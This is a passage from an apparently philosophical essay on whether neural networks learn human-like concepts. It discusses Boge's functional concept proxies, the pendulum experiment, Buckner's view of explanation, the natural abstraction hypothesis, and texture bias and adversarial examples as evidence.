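This test is too strict for recognising objects. Trimming a cat's whiskers does not turn it into another animal, yet the whiskers are a real feature of the cat. Buckner concedes that the test may be too strict for some sciences. A better test for photographs is to change the object and the camera one at a time. If the pattern changes when a dog replaces the cat in front of the same camera, but stays when someone photographs the cat with a different camera, it probably comes from the cat.

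### Concepts and stand-ins for concepts

A feature may be real and predictive without being a concept. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) uses a modest standard for concepts that some animals can meet. For example, the parrot Alex could say whether objects had the same colour or shape, even if it had never seen them before. On the account Boge adopts, having a concept of red requires at least one contrasting colour and two contrasting properties of another kind, such as round and square, that can combine with the colours.

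Boge argues that current networks have only "functional concept proxies", internal patterns that function as concepts in some tasks but fail in others. The evidence includes a network that generated pictures of bedrooms. Some of its units produced beds, while others produced greyish-violet smudges. Researchers improved the pictures by switching off the smudge units. Boge thinks that a network with a concept of a bedroom would not treat smudges as part of one. Freiesleben is less sceptical and concludes that networks may learn both human and non-human concepts, though not in single units.

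Boge argues that adversarial examples don't show that networks have alien concepts. If a police officer failed to recognise a fugitive wearing a little make-up, we would wonder what was wrong with the officer rather than credit him with alien concepts. The comparison is a good argument against crediting the network with a concept of a panda, but the network may still have been responding to something real. If the officer had been looking for a small scar, make-up could have hidden it, even though the scar was a real and usually reliable mark.

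#### When prediction outruns understanding

Researchers often compare networks that rely on shortcuts to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its trainer. Boge worries about the opposite case, an "Actually Smart Hans", in which a network succeeds by using features that predict well on new data but that people have no concepts for.

Boge describes an experiment with a simulated pendulum that shows how a network could learn a meaningful feature that people don't recognize. Iten and colleagues trained a network to predict the pendulum's future position from its past ones, passing the information through three internal units. One unit came to match the strength of the restoring force, another matched the damping, and the third hardly responded. The researchers could interpret the first two because they already knew which quantities to compare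 them with. Without a concept of damping, they would have seen that the second unit helped the network predict the pendulum's position, but they wouldn't have known what it represented.

*Digging deeper with deep learning?* argues that networks give people explanatory understanding only under conditions that are difficult to satisfy. Buckner answers this kind of worry by arguing that ease of understanding is only one virtue of an explanation. Others are precision, factual accuracy, agreement with existing theory and insensitivity to background conditions, and strength in these might make up for features that people can't grasp. This defence is plausible for the quantities in the pendulum experiment but weaker for the faint patterns in photographs, because tiny changes to the image destroy those patterns.

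### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has proposed a reason to expect networks and people to arrive at similar concepts. An abstraction, in Wentworth's sense, is a summary that discards most details of a thing but keeps what matters for predicting its effects elsewhere. If *X* is the full description, *f*(*X*) the summary and *Y* almost anything far away from *X*, then

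$$P(Y\mid X)\approx P(Y\mid f(X)).$$

A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but we can predict the rest of the machine from little more than the gear's angle. Astronomers can likewise treat a star as a single heavy point when calculating a planet's orbit.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that most things in the world have short summaries like these, that very different learners will find roughly the same ones, and that everyday human concepts are among them. A weaker version is that there is a limited number of useful summaries, and which ones a learner finds depends on its data and needs. Researchers have found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several networks, which is consistent with both versions.

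#### Texture bias

Standard networks' reliance on texture looks like evidence against the hypothesis. A defender can answer that the hypothesis predicts similar concepts only for learners with similar information. People see a moving, three-dimensional world, while these networks learned from still photographs, often cropped to a small piece during training. If this difference explains the reliance on texture, networks with more human-like input should rely more on shape. Larger crops and training that imitates an infant's vision both did increase shape bias, although neither gave the networks moving scenes.

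Another reason texture bias is weak evidence against the hypothesis is that people also have a concept of elephant skin, but give it less weight than the outline of a cat.

#### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are a more serious problem because many transfer between separately trained networks, so the networks seem to converge on patterns that people don't use. This supports the claim that different learners find the same summaries, but it counts against the claim that those summaries include human concepts. The convergence is also limited, since Li and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between networks trained in different ways.

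A defender might say, in line with Olah's conjecture, that these networks are immature and that better data or larger networks would make their concepts clearer. The training photographs may also lack the information needed to pick out the differences that matter to people.

The definition of an abstraction suggests another defence. A faint pattern of pixels may predict the label of one photograph, but it probably reveals little about how the cat moves, what it sounds like or how it would look to another camera. If so, the pattern is not a natural abstraction of a cat, and a network that had to predict many things about cats should rely on it less. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that non-robust features are of little use to other training methods. However, training without labels has not removed the mismatch, since people can hardly recognise the late-stage metamers of such networks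 either.

#### What would count against the hypothesis

If defenders attribute every mismatch to immature models, no result can count against them. They need a measure of maturity that does not refer to human concepts, such as accuracy on photographs from new sources, and they need to choose it before comparing features. Several results would then be hard to explain away:

- Mature networks with the same information, but different designs and training methods, rely on different features. This would count against convergence.
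- Mature networks agree on a feature that works with new cameras and in other tasks, but people cannot learn it even with long practice. This would count against the match with human concepts.
- The mismatch with people stays the same or grows as networks do better on new sources. This would count against blaming immaturity.

The evidence on the last of these is mixed. Larger image networks tend to rely more on shape, as defenders would hope. But Zimmermann and colleagues found that units in larger networks were no easier to understand. Networks that classify ordinary photographs very accurately also still fail under small perturbations. None of these studies fixed a measure of maturity in advance.

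It would also be hard to show that people cannot learn a feature. Their failure to learn it would count as evidence only after serious attempts to teach them, as the ophthalmologists' training showed.
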